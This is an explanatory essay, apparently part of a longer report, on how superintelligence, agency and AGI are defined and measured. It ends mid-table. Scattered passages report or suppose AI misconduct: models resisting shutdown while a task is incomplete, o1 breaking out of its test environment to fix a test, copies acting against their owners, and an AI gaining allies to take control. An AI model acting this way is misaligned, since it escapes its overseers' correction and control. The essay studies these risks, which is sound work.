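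Hanson has the better evidence about ordinary innovation. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he cites research showing that most progress comes from many small advances, with only an occasional larger one. Yudkowsky replies that AI research may stop following the ordinary pattern once AI does it. But recursive improvement helps anyone who has the system, including a rival who steals or copies it. A fast feedback loop therefore produces one dominant project only if that project can also keep its improvements to itself, and software is easy to copy. One reader of Katja Grace's summary remarked that a country leaving a shared nuclear programme would have to build reactors, while a country leaving a shared AI project might need only some stolen thumb drives.

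### From capability to control

Even a huge lead in capability may not give anyone control. Katja Grace observes that all the copies of one AI could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, if different parties controlled different copies. Technologies usually do spread to many parties. In her example, a lone inventor of writing would have been foolish to keep it secret in the hope of seizing power. The advantage also depends on what technology everyone else has. An encyclopedia entry, *Decisive strategic advantage*, notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might be insufficient today.

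The usual reply is that conquest doesn't require most of the world's wealth. Readers of the same summary cited Cortés and Pizarro, who overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires with a few hundred men each. Others objected that these conquests depended heavily on European diseases and large numbers of local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, answered that an AI could find allies too, for instance by advising one side in a human war and ending up in charge. Christiano still thought AI was better suited to production than to war, and that governments were more likely to confiscate a very rich firm's assets than the firm was to steal everyone else's.

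Step 4 also needs support, because a power may decline to use its advantage. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander compares superintelligence to the atomic bomb, which only the United States had in 1947. John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had its own bomb, but the government didn't. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage. Alexander adds that a superintelligence might allow a bloodless change of regime, which would tempt leaders who would never start a nuclear war.

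Popular writing often treats the dominance of a single system as part of what "superintelligence" means. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, begins, "Superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage." This is a forecast about who gets superintelligence and when, and it would be false if a rival had an equal system the following month. Readers can also take the word to mean more than its users intend. The computer scientist Ernest Davis attributed to Bostrom the view that a superintelligence would achieve "virtual omnipotence", but MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replied that Bostrom had not claimed this.

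### Concepts built for many systems

Other writers have described very advanced AI without a dominant system. *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report by the engineer Eric Drexler, proposed *comprehensive AI services*, a large collection of AI systems that each do a bounded job, such as translating a text or designing a chip. Together they can do any task people want done, including developing new services. The collection could reach superintelligent performance, and even speed up its own development by automating AI research, without any one system being general or running the rest. One company could still come to control most of the services.

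*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, applies a similar idea to AGI. A *patchwork AGI* is a group of agents, none of them an AGI, whose complementary skills add up to general intelligence. They might form something like an automated company, or trade in a market whose prices combine what each of them knows. Suppose one agent reads contracts, another writes software and a third handles payments. Together they can run a business, but testing each one separately would find no AGI. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) calls for ways to detect general capability in the network, because checks on single agents can't establish that the whole system is safe.

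A world with many AI systems could still end badly. In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a "production web", in which companies hand their management to AI because those that don't are driven out of business. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, in ways too fast and complicated for people to follow, and gradually use up resources that humans need to survive, such as drinkable water and breathable air. This happens without anyone gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Doubts about the singleton argument are therefore a reason to expect different dangers, but only partly a reason to expect fewer.

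### One system or many?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term *powerful AI*. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defines it as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, work by itself on tasks that take days or weeks, and control robots and laboratory equipment remotely. The computers used to train it can run millions of copies, which can work separately or together, each at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

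That phrase describes a country's worth of minds in one company's building, so it is unclear whether to count one system or millions. Some variations show how the counts come apart:

| Arrangement | Models | Running copies | Parties in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company runs all the copies | 1 | millions | 1 |
| The company sells copies outright to 1,000 rival firms | 1 | millions | 1,000 |
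| Three rival companies each run their own model | 3 | millions | 3 |
| Thousands of firms run specialized services | thousands | millions | thousands |

The right count depends on the question. An economist measuring how much work gets done should count copies and account for their speed. A security engineer should count models, because a flaw in one copy is probably present in all the others. Bostrom's argument concerns the number of parties that can independently direct the copies or shut them down. By that count, the first arrangement is unipolar if no rival has anything comparable, and the second is multipolar.

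Legal ownership is only a rough guide to that number. A government might be able to commandeer the datacenter, or the copies might stop obeying their owners. Under Bostrom's concept of a singleton, separate individuals who come to share fundamentally the same values could also count together as one "agency". A thousand firms might each believe they controlled their own copies while the copies acted together. Whether that could happen depends on whether the copies have goals of their own.

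### A higher bar

The June 2026 report by Genewein and colleagues avoids deciding between individuals and collectives by setting a threshold high enough for both. It uses "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Under this definition, a single ASI may consist of millions of copies.

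They illustrate this with a thought experiment in which tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly a whole research field or a large corporation, spend ten years on one problem using 2010 technology. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The fixed year matters because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without a fixed year, humans could match an ASI at any task by first building an ASI and then asking it to do the task. They also consider defining an ASI as a system whose results no longer improve when a large group of humans is added. They reject this definition partly because it might set a much higher bar, and partly because people might wrongly infer that humans had no role left.

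Behind these informal definitions is a mathematical measure of intelligence, the Legg-Hutter score:

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*).

Here *π* is the agent, and the sum runs over every computable environment *μ*. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. The score is continuous, with no natural boundary between AGI and ASI. It is also impossible to compute, so it supports the idea of a scale but cannot be used to test a system.

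A system that surpassed the best individual in nearly every field, but not a good research institute, would meet Bostrom's general definition of superintelligence but would not be ASI. A million AGIs could together qualify as ASI even if none of them was more intelligent than a person. Success in a few domains isn't enough under either definition. The report mentions AI that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, but its authors still judge current models not general enough even for AGI.

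The higher bar need not mean a much later date. Twenty thousand experts working for ten years supply 200,000 years of labour. A machine that runs day and night works about 8,760 hours a year, compared with roughly 2,000 for a person, so about 46,000 expert-level copies running at human speed could supply the same labour in one year. A company with the millions of copies Amodei describes would have more than enough from the first day. Any further delay would come from tasks that can't be divided, poor coordination, or problems that need a kind of insight the copies lack.

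Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI, which could all operate at once: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, collectives of agents, and AI that improves AI. A collective could grow out of a market, or a central planner could run it. Central planning may work better for machines than for people, since an AGI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee and would need few layers of management. But human groups benefit from their members' diversity, and Genewein and colleagues leave open whether copies of one model can gain as much from working together.

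The collective route matters most if single models stop improving. One possible obstacle is an "abstraction barrier" that would prevent systems trained on human concepts from forming fundamentally new ones. According to the report, a model trained only on pre-Newtonian science probably couldn't have reasoned its way to general relativity. If the barrier is real, individual systems might stall near human level while large groups of them still reached ASI. All the routes would face another obstacle, because improvement needs feedback and nobody yet knows how to evaluate general work too advanced for human experts to judge.

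Setting the bar this high also brings the definition closer to Bostrom's third step. A system that outperformed every large organization at engineering, strategy and persuasion would have many of the abilities needed for a decisive strategic advantage. It still might not gain that advantage, because a rival could own another such system, and factories and weapons take time to build however clever the designer is. A company could also cross the bar without releasing a new model, by connecting systems it already had or renting more computers. Evaluators who tested models one at a time would miss this.

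## Agency: whether advanced AI must pursue goals of its own

Copies of one AI could act together against their owners only if they had goals of their own. Some definitions of advanced AI require such goals, others require only that a system can work without supervision, and many require neither.

Agency, the capacity to choose and carry out plans in pursuit of goals, comes in degrees. Suppose a laboratory uses AI to look for a malaria drug:

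- *Answering*: the system estimates how likely a compound is to kill the parasite.
- *Planning*: it works out which forty experiments to run and in what order, but people run them.
- *Acting with tools*: it orders the compounds, operates the laboratory's robots and revises its plan until it finds a drug or the budget runs out.
- *Holding goals across tasks*: when the laboratory gives it other work, it keeps looking for malaria drugs anyway.

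A system that acts with tools may get all its goals from the laboratory and drop them when told to. A system that keeps goals from one task to the next has goals of its own in the sense that worries people. The physicist Aguirre (2025) notes in *Keep the Future Human* that an AI's goal can come from its training (a Go program tries to win), its user (a chatbot does the task it receives) or the system itself.

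Autonomy, the extent to which a system works without supervision, is different from agency. An automatic weather station runs unattended for years without planning anything, while a coding agent that needs approval for every command has a lot of agency but little autonomy. Generality is also different from agency, since a chess program pursues the goal of winning with superhuman skill but can't do anything else.

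*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) divides agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system; a person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has none. *Goal-directedness* is a preference for some outcomes over others. *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. A system can very easily be goal-directed in this sense. A program that estimates as accurately as it can whether a tumour is malignant has no preference, but it acquires one if its designers make missed cancers count double. According to the paper, that alone doesn't make it dangerous, because a system needs all three pillars to escape human control.

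### Where agency enters the definitions

OpenAI's charter reserves the term "AGI" for "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most economically valuable work. Under this definition, a system that needed approval for every step would not be AGI, however good its work. The charter does not specify who chooses the system's goals, but OpenAI's *built for broad benefit* gives people a long-term role in "deciding what is worth doing". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI without mentioning autonomy, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

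The best-known definition to include goals is a definition of intelligence itself. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They based it on psychologists' definitions, most of which connect intelligence with success, and success requires a goal. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), a longer treatment, grants that something could be intelligent in an abstract sense without a goal, but its intelligence would then be unobservable and have no practical consequence.

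The mathematics behind the definition requires much less than the word "goal" suggests. At each step the environment sends the system an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the system sends back an action. The Legg-Hutter score adds up these rewards. The environment determines what earns a reward, so the goal comes from outside the system. An "agent" is any rule that turns the history so far into a next action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the action. A program that always prints 1 does perfectly there without having a goal in any ordinary sense. Their definition therefore doesn't entail that an intelligent system wants anything or carries a goal from one environment to the next.

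Other definitions of intelligence range from requiring no goals to requiring that the system have its own. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes the view of the AI researcher Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Minai (2025), in *Position Paper*, defines general intelligence as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment "on its own behalf" in almost any situation, which makes a perfectly obedient AGI close to a contradiction.

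Definitions based on tasks or effects don't mention agency, but the tasks may require it. High-level machine intelligence has to do everything that workers do, including jobs such as managing a building site, which require planning and acting. The machine still need not have any goal that lasts beyond the job. Transformative AI could even be passive, if people changed society enough by acting on its answers.

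### From capability to agency

Many writers expect highly capable AI to be agentic even when a definition doesn't require it. They argue that useful work needs long plans, that long plans need stable goals, and that markets reward systems that act. This is worrying because a system can achieve almost any goal more reliably if it keeps running and gains resources, so even a harmless-looking goal could lead it to preserve itself and seek power.

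Much valuable work needs long plans, but some does not. Running a factory takes thousands of connected decisions, while estimating whether a compound is toxic may take none. The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that action improves prediction too, because a system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think will learn more efficiently than one that can't. Medical statisticians already benefit from such choices, since a trial that analyses results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the usual number of patients. This is a good argument for letting AI choose experiments, but doing so requires only the aim of reducing uncertainty about one question, and that aim can end when the question is answered.

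The premise about stable goals could mean goals that last for one project or goals that persist across projects. A week-long project needs only a goal that lasts the week, which a text file can store. But even a temporary goal can cause trouble. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which some leading models resisted shutdown while a task was incomplete.

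Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *The Hot Mess of AI* about how consistently models pursue any goal. They gave models each task at least thirty times and split the errors into *bias* and *variance*. If a model picks the same wrong answer every time, its error is all bias, as one would expect from a system that consistently pursues the wrong goal. If its answers vary at random, much of the error is variance. The share of error due to variance, which they call "error-incoherence", rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions on science questions, software repairs and safety questions. Longer attempts at the same question were also less coherent, so question difficulty doesn't fully explain the rise. Larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less consistent errors on the hardest questions.

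These results are evidence against the idea that a system must already pursue goals steadily to do long tasks. They are weaker evidence about future systems. The models dated from 2025, and combining several attempts reduced the incoherence, so a developer who wants steadier behaviour can use that method. Bias is also an imperfect sign of a wrong goal, because a model that misremembers a date the same way every time is biased too.

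The premise about markets is the best supported. Gwern argues that people want to be at their destination rather than get good advice about which route to drive. Human approval also takes time. If it accounts for half the delay in each decision a share-trading system makes, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the system's speed. Bengio et al. also point to military competition, and cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion dollars.

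Customers pay for systems that act, but few would pay for one that kept pursuing its own projects, so goals that outlast a task would have to arise as a side effect. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that they will, because training AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven. Its example is OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The model took initiative on an assigned task, which is different from having a lasting goal. Minai argues that even a robot waiter would need self-motivation, since nobody can specify every situation in advance. But a waiter who decides to mop up a spill is still serving the restaurant's goal. Minai takes animals as the model, and they have drives such as self-preservation because their ancestors had to survive on their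 own.

There is therefore strong reason to expect that companies will build AI that plans and acts, but much weaker reason to expect that this AI will have goals of its own. That possibility still matters because developers can't yet reliably check which goals their training has produced.

### Capable systems that are not agents

In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, then a charity evaluator, proposed "tool AI" as an alternative to AI agents, using Google Maps as an example. Both a tool and an agent can calculate which action would best achieve some result, but the tool only displays the answer, while the agent carries it out. Google Maps has no goal that would be served by tricking a driver into taking a particular route.

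Bengio's "Scientist AI" is the most developed proposal of this kind. It is meant to answer any question with a probability, and to predict what agents will do without being one. The 2026 paper traces unwanted goals to two features of current training. Models that imitate human text may imitate human drives, and models that earn rewards for pleasing people learn to influence them. The design changes both:

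1. Developers label most text as a claim that somebody made. The training data contains "Author A wrote X", and the system separately estimates whether X is true. A novel in which a robot vows to survive becomes evidence about novelists, not an example to copy.
2. The system, called the Predictor, learns from a fixed dataset. Developers never reward or select a version for what happened after people used its predictions.
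3. Ordinary software outside the Predictor, called the scaffold, holds any goal and proposes actions. The Predictor estimates the probability of harm, and the software blocks actions above a set threshold.

If developers of an AI that forecasts bank failures kept whichever version's forecasts came true most often, they might favour one whose alarming forecasts caused bank runs. Training only on a fixed dataset of past records removes that incentive. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), the scaffold proposes installing a software patch. Depending on the predicted consequences, the patch is installed, held for human approval or replaced with a safer option.

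The 2026 paper also proves a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. At any given level of accuracy, this chance is at most *C* × *R*, where *R* is the largest share of possible Predictors that are dangerous and *C* is the most that training can multiply this share. If one Predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could raise that share a thousandfold, the chance would be at most one in a million. Nobody has measured *C* or *R*. The paper argues that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that *C* is small because training never rewards consequences. Both arguments are plausible, but the labelling system exists only as a list of requirements, and the bound doesn't cover honest mistakes or misuse.

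Aguirre reads "AGI" as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and sees the danger in systems that are high in all three, a combination he thinks only humans have had so far. A self-driving car is autonomous and skilled but only in a narrow field, while a chatbot that waits for instructions has generality and some intelligence but little autonomy. His proposal, which doesn't depend on a new kind of training, would make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three, and give more limited systems a safe harbour from that liability.

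Aguirre's three properties differ from Bengio's three pillars. A brilliant general system that strongly prefers one outcome and controls many machines, but needs a person's approval for each action, has all of Bengio's pillars without Aguirre's autonomy. Its safety depends on how well the person can check its proposals, and Gwern gives reasons for pessimism. In "advanced chess", where people and programs played as teams, the human partners at first improved the play. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

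### Turning a predictor into an agent

The main objection to non-agentic AI is that anyone can turn it into an agent. A user asks the system what a skilled agent would do next to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, reports the result and asks again. A short program can run this loop without the user. Bengio and colleagues concede this in their 2025 paper and say that laws and treaties would also be necessary. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool might itself recommend the conversion. When someone asks for the best plan with the resources available, the answer may be to let the AI act, since it is one of those resources.

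Conversion would keep some of the benefits. The goal would be written in the program, where people could read and change it, and the underlying Predictor could still estimate the harm from each step. But the loop could bring back some dangerous behaviour even if the Predictor had no preferences. A skilled agent with an ambitious goal might well avoid being switched off, so accurately predicting such an agent's next move could produce a plan for avoiding shutdown. Safety would then depend on the harm check, which a careless or malicious user could remove. Scientist AI therefore protects better against hidden, unintended goals than against people who deliberately build agents.

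### An answerer and an agent

A hypothetical system correctly answers every scientific question but never starts anything. A typical agent product of 2026, by comparison, takes an instruction, uses a computer for minutes or hours, and stops when it finishes the task.

| Definition | Scientific answerer | Agent product of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Not AGI, because it isn't autonomous | Fairly autonomous, but doesn't outperform people at most work |
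| OpenAI's "generally smarter than humans" | AGI, if science is general enough | Depends on which abilities count |
| Legg and Hutter's intelligence | High reward for answering, little where it must act | Earns reward in more kinds of environment; there is no pass mark |
| Minai's general intelligence | No, because it does nothing on its own behalf | No, because it acts for its user |
| Aguirre's danger zone | Outside, because it lacks autonomy | Closer, and moves further in as skill and autonomy rise |
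| Transformative AI | Yes, if people's use of its answers transforms society | Yes, if its use transforms society |

A company could have the agent consult the question-answering system before each step. Together, the two might meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, even though neither does alone.

Which system is more worrying depends on the harm in question. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish the fear of an AI takeover from the wish for AI that does its tasks reliably. Only the fear assumes a system that optimizes for some result in the world. The two concerns can conflict, because inventing fewer facts makes a system more reliable but would also make a scheming system more competent.

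A health authority concerned about biological weapons should worry about AI systems that only answer questions, since a malicious person can supply the goal and act on the answers. A labour ministry has more reason to watch AI agents, which can replace the person who used to act on the answers. A business that lets an agent edit its customer records should prepare for erratic mistakes as well as consistent ones.

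Anyone concerned about takeover needs to know whether an AI system's goals persist, and neither a high test score nor long unsupervised work can show that. Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI therefore makes agentic planning a separate condition. A more direct test of persistence would be to cancel a task, assign a conflicting one, and see whether the system still works towards the old goal.

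## Artificial general intelligence: which tasks, which humans, which test

Definitions of AGI can leave out goals, but almost all of them compare machines with people. Anyone applying such a definition has to know which tasks count, which people set the standard and what evidence is enough. In autumn 2026, well-informed people looking at much the same models disagreed about whether AGI had arrived years earlier, had just arrived or had not yet arrived.

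### From Gubrud to OpenAI's charter

In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) trace the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. Gubrud's AGI would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and work in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Most later definitions dropped the comparison with the brain, which concerns how the machine works, and kept only the criteria for what it can do.

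Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel popularized the term "artificial general intelligence" among computer scientists from 2001. They meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Goertzel made the term the title of a 2007 book at Legg's suggestion, according to IBM. The name was partly a protest by researchers who thought that chess programs like Deep Blue had distracted the field from its original goal, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, calls the term "a pejorative" because it implied that everyone else was wasting time on small problems.

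Early tests for AGI often involved the physical world. In the coffee test, usually attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must enter a stranger's home and make coffee. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) adds Goertzel's robot college student, which must attend classes and earn a degree, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, which asks whether machines can do the jobs people do. But robots kept struggling with laundry and doorknobs. Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that definitions then narrowed to cognitive tasks, and later to what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

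OpenAI's 2018 charter raised the standard from matching people to outperforming them, and widened the scope from typical cognitive tasks to most economically valuable work. Taken literally, that includes physical work such as plumbing. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include it, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

### Tasks, people and price

A definition based on economic value may leave out unpaid work. Putting a child to bed is economically valuable when a nanny does it, but may not be when a parent does. Morris and colleagues instead count non-physical tasks that people value for any reason, and require the ability to learn new skills and to know when to ask for help. They also count what a system could do, whether or not anyone uses it. If a model read X-rays better than most radiologists but the law kept it out of hospitals, its skill would still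 count, though not under a definition based on the number of workers replaced.

The choice of people to compare a system with can matter just as much. Most adults can't translate a contract from Finnish into Korean at all, so even a terrible translation would beat the typical adult's. Morris and colleagues instead compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. To be rated "Competent" at this task, it would have to do at least as well as half of the people who can translate between the two languages. Below that level is "Emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person), and above it are "Expert" (at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults), "Exceptional" (the 99th) and "Superhuman" (better than everyone). A general system has to reach a level on most cognitive tasks to be given that rating. In 2023, they rated ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI". Scientific American notes that the scheme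 doesn't specify which tasks to use or how many make a system general.

Legg's "minimal AGI" avoids the Finnish problem because it only has to handle the cognitive tasks that most people can typically perform. His "full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI* describes a two-part test. The system first has to pass a broad set of typical human tasks, and then teams of people with full access to it spend months looking for one it fails. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that Legg has lowered the standard. He calls beating typical people a subtle but dramatic change from how he and Legg had discussed AGI a year earlier.

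Other definitions compare AI with human experts. The business professor Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, defines *top-expert-dominating AI* (TED-AI) as a system at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

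Most of these definitions ignore cost. Suppose a system prepares a tax return as well as an accountant does, but the computing costs $5,000 and the accountant charges $300. The system would satisfy a definition based on ability, but no accountant would lose work to it. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the milestone in surveys of AI researchers, requires machines to be cheaper than workers. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks better and more affordably than people.

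| Definition | Tasks | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Outperforms humans |
| Competent AGI | Most non-physical tasks, including learning | Median skilled adult |
| Minimal AGI | Cognitive tasks most people can do | Typical person |
| Mollick's definition | Most intellectual tasks on a computer | Most experts |
| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Top experts |
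| HLMI | Every task | Better and cheaper than workers |

### Learning speed and task length

All the definitions in the table are about what a system can do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill alone is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data. If one chess player reaches a certain rating after 200 games and another needs 20 million, they are equally skilled, but the first learns far more efficiently. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns built-in knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it wasn't prepared for. The definition sets no pass mark, and a system with modest skills could do very well on it.

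In 2023 another AI researcher, Richard Ngo, proposed adding a time limit to the definition. A system is a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-minute AGI would have to answer questions about a short text better than experts who have a minute. A one-month AGI would also have to carry out projects such as building a large piece of software better than experts who have a month. This definition replaces the question of whether AGI has arrived with the question of how long experts need to outperform the system.

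METR's time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a newer and harder set of tasks.

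A model with a 27-hour horizon is not necessarily a 27-hour AGI, because METR's tasks are largely about software, while Ngo's definition covers most cognitive tasks. A model also fails half the time on tasks at its horizon, which might be fine for code that a computer can check but not for legal advice. And a task's length is only a rough guide to its difficulty. Transcribing interviews could take a person 27 hours without requiring any planning, whereas a ten-minute puzzle may need a new idea. Anyone who wanted to define AGI by a time horizon would have to choose the tasks, the success rate and the length, and METR's measurements don't determine what those should be.

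### Scoring ten cognitive domains

For Hendrycks and colleagues, an AGI has to equal or surpass a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its mental abilities. They turn this into a score from 0 to 100 per cent:

1. They start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results.
2. They choose ten broad abilities and give each a weight of 10 per cent.
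3. They divide each ability into narrower ones. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, consists of deduction (2 points), induction (4), understanding other people's beliefs (2), planning (1) and adapting to unstated rules (1).
4. Graders test a system on each narrow ability, using the best tests available at the time. GPT-5 earned 2, 2, 2, 1 and 0 points for reasoning, a total of 7.
5. They add up the points. A system is AGI only at 100 per cent.

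| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The project's website, also called *A Definition of AGI*, still listed only these two models in August 2026, so the best-known AGI score was a year out of date.

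The profile is more informative than the total. A system could score 90 per cent while remembering nothing from one day to the next, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that such "amnesia" would severely limit it. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore replaces the ordinary average with a family of means:

*M*(*p*) = ((*x*₁^*p* + … + *x*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*).

Each *x* is the share of the available points that a system earned in one domain. When *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, which is 57 per cent for GPT-5. Lower values of *p* penalize unevenness more heavily. GPT-5 gets 49 per cent at *p* = 0.5, and its score falls to zero as *p* approaches 0 because it scored zero on storing memories. *Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* combines the results for a range of *p* into a score of about 24 per cent. The same test results therefore put GPT-5 either more than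 halfway to AGI or less than a quarter of the way there, depending on how the domain scores are combined.

The theory of human abilities can't settle which figure is better. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that the score's developer is free to choose the weights, the rule for combining them and the conditions for testing memory. The memory conditions alone could change the score by ten points. A model can recall yesterday's meeting by reading notes it saved to a file. An employer would probably care only whether the notes worked, but Hendrycks and colleagues regard similar workarounds as "contortions" that hide a missing ability.

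The standard is also stricter than "well-educated adult" suggests, because a perfect score requires mastery of all ten domains, including speech recognition and musical judgment. A deaf professor would lose points for auditory processing and so fall short of the standard for AGI, despite having general intelligence.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said, "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) interprets Brockman's remark as a historical claim that people may one day date the era from Astra. On that reading, nobody could check the claim in 2026. Shortly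 before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an extremely vague term, according to *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When has AGI really arrived?") (吴, 2026).

Other claims did come with a definition. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that "we got AGI when we started to have language". His criterion is generality, and he considers a language model general because people can ask it to do an open-ended range of things, even if it does many of them badly. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester concluded that Astra met a definition Forrester had published 13 months earlier, which requires some ability to learn and to clarify goals through conversation.

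Two veterans of the field disagreed. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet, an objection consistent with Chollet's definition. Goertzel found that Astra made work faster but lacked a creative spark, which Legg's full AGI would need but minimal AGI might not.

### Five definitions applied to the models of late 2026

Four results from late 2026 help to test these claims.

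The first is mathematical. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he found it with Claude, the company's AI.

The Remote Labor Index covers more ordinary work. AI agents attempt real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis, and human judges compare the results with a paid professional's, as the Center for AI Safety describes in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5 per cent of projects when the index appeared in 2025, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude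 Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize organization, tests how well a system learns. It gives no instructions, so players must work out the goal and rules by experimenting. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. It also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of the puzzles' levels. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent with its reasoning preserved, while Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 per cent on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) and review of Astra 6.2. ARC Prize warns that even a perfect score does not prove a system is AGI.

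The research group Epoch AI tried to automate its own staff. In October it gave six models eleven tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leading models averaged 65 per cent (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In another round in November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, but no model met the standard for employees on any task, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* If every piece of work falls short of that standard, someone still has to finish each one, even with an average of 82 per cent.

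| Definition | Do the best models qualify? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Competent AGI | Close, but not shown | Far above the median in mathematics, but level with professionals on only 41.3% of freelance projects |
| OpenAI's charter | No | They don't outperform people at most computer work, let alone manual work |
| Minimal AGI | Depends on the setup | People can solve the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles; models solve them all only with extra software |
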